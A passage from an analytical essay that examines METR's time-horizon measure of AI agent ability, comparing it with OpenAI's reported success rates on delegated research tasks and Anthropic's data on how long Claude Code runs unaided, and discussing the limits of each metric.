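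Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't represent equal gains in ability, and a horizon can grow quickly while crossing the flat region. This objection is weaker for recent models, whose 50% horizons are well above 30 minutes. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time. It thought this was relatively unlikely to move the results outside the existing confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide.

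The human timings are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if most people give up on a task and one expert finishes it in two hours, it counts as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points to a bias in the other direction. Its contractors are new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who does equivalent work every day.

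The doubling time is more robust and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every human time is too low by the same proportion, all the horizons shift together and their growth rate stays the same. An error that increases with task length would distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short, and the growth in horizons would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

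### Tidy tasks and delegated research

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs are not like this, and the first criticism in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR scored it holistically instead of with an automatic test. METR responds that the horizon describes a particular set of tasks and is not an estimate of how much of a job a model can do. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different.

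Companies' records of their own work offer a less tidy test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents completed research tasks that staff had handed to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
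|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages don't show how much results differ between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A single time horizon therefore can't describe how agents perform on both kinds of task.

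The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. If agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of the other kind of work, an equal mix gives an average of 52%. If three quarters of the tasks are checks, the average rises to 65.5% with no change in the agent. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could run its March agents on a sample of the October tasks.

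We can use these figures for a rough comparison with METR's measure. If we place each group at its geometric midpoint and draw a logistic curve through the two March figures, it crosses 50% at about 50 minutes. The October curve crosses 50% at 2.2 hours, so the 50% horizon has grown 2.6-fold. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter. These 80% figures are only suggestive, since they lie far outside the measured range and each curve rests on two points, but they raise the possibility that the 50% and 80% horizons do not grow together in real work as they have on METR's tasks.

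Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same report and similar data from Google. Naam uses METR's data to project 80% success horizons for the same models, and these are 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projected horizon did.

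The gap is too large to dismiss, but it does not show that METR's measurements are wrong. Naam's projections use a general index of benchmark scores to estimate horizons that METR did not measure, and some of those estimates are above the 16-hour limit. The 80% threshold is also especially sensitive to flawed requests. If a quarter of delegated tasks are impossible because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. METR removes such problems from its suite, but they occur in real workplaces. The best reading is that METR's horizon shows growth on well-specified tasks but greatly overstates how much ordinary work people can hand over and expect to get back finished.

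### How long agents work unaided

A company can also record how long its agents run before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

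This near-doubling in about three months probably has different causes from METR's trend, though the two look similar. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, which need not mean that the agent had become less capable. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people may have gone from holiday projects back to more narrowly defined work.

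Running time can fall when a model improves, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. An agent stuck in a loop may also produce a very long turn. Running time should therefore be recorded alongside a measure of success. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are better evidence of progress than longer turns, although Claude itself judged which tasks were difficult and whether they succeeded, and the staff may have changed what they asked for.

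Anthropic contrasts its 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The two figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's is elapsed time and METR's is how long a person would need to do the work. An agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would be consistent with both.

Total running time is an even less direct measure of task length, because it can rise without any agent completing a longer task than before. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. That is about 46 hours of agent time, which could come from two agents working almost around the clock or from 46 agents working for an hour each. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, so much of the total came from parallel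 work.
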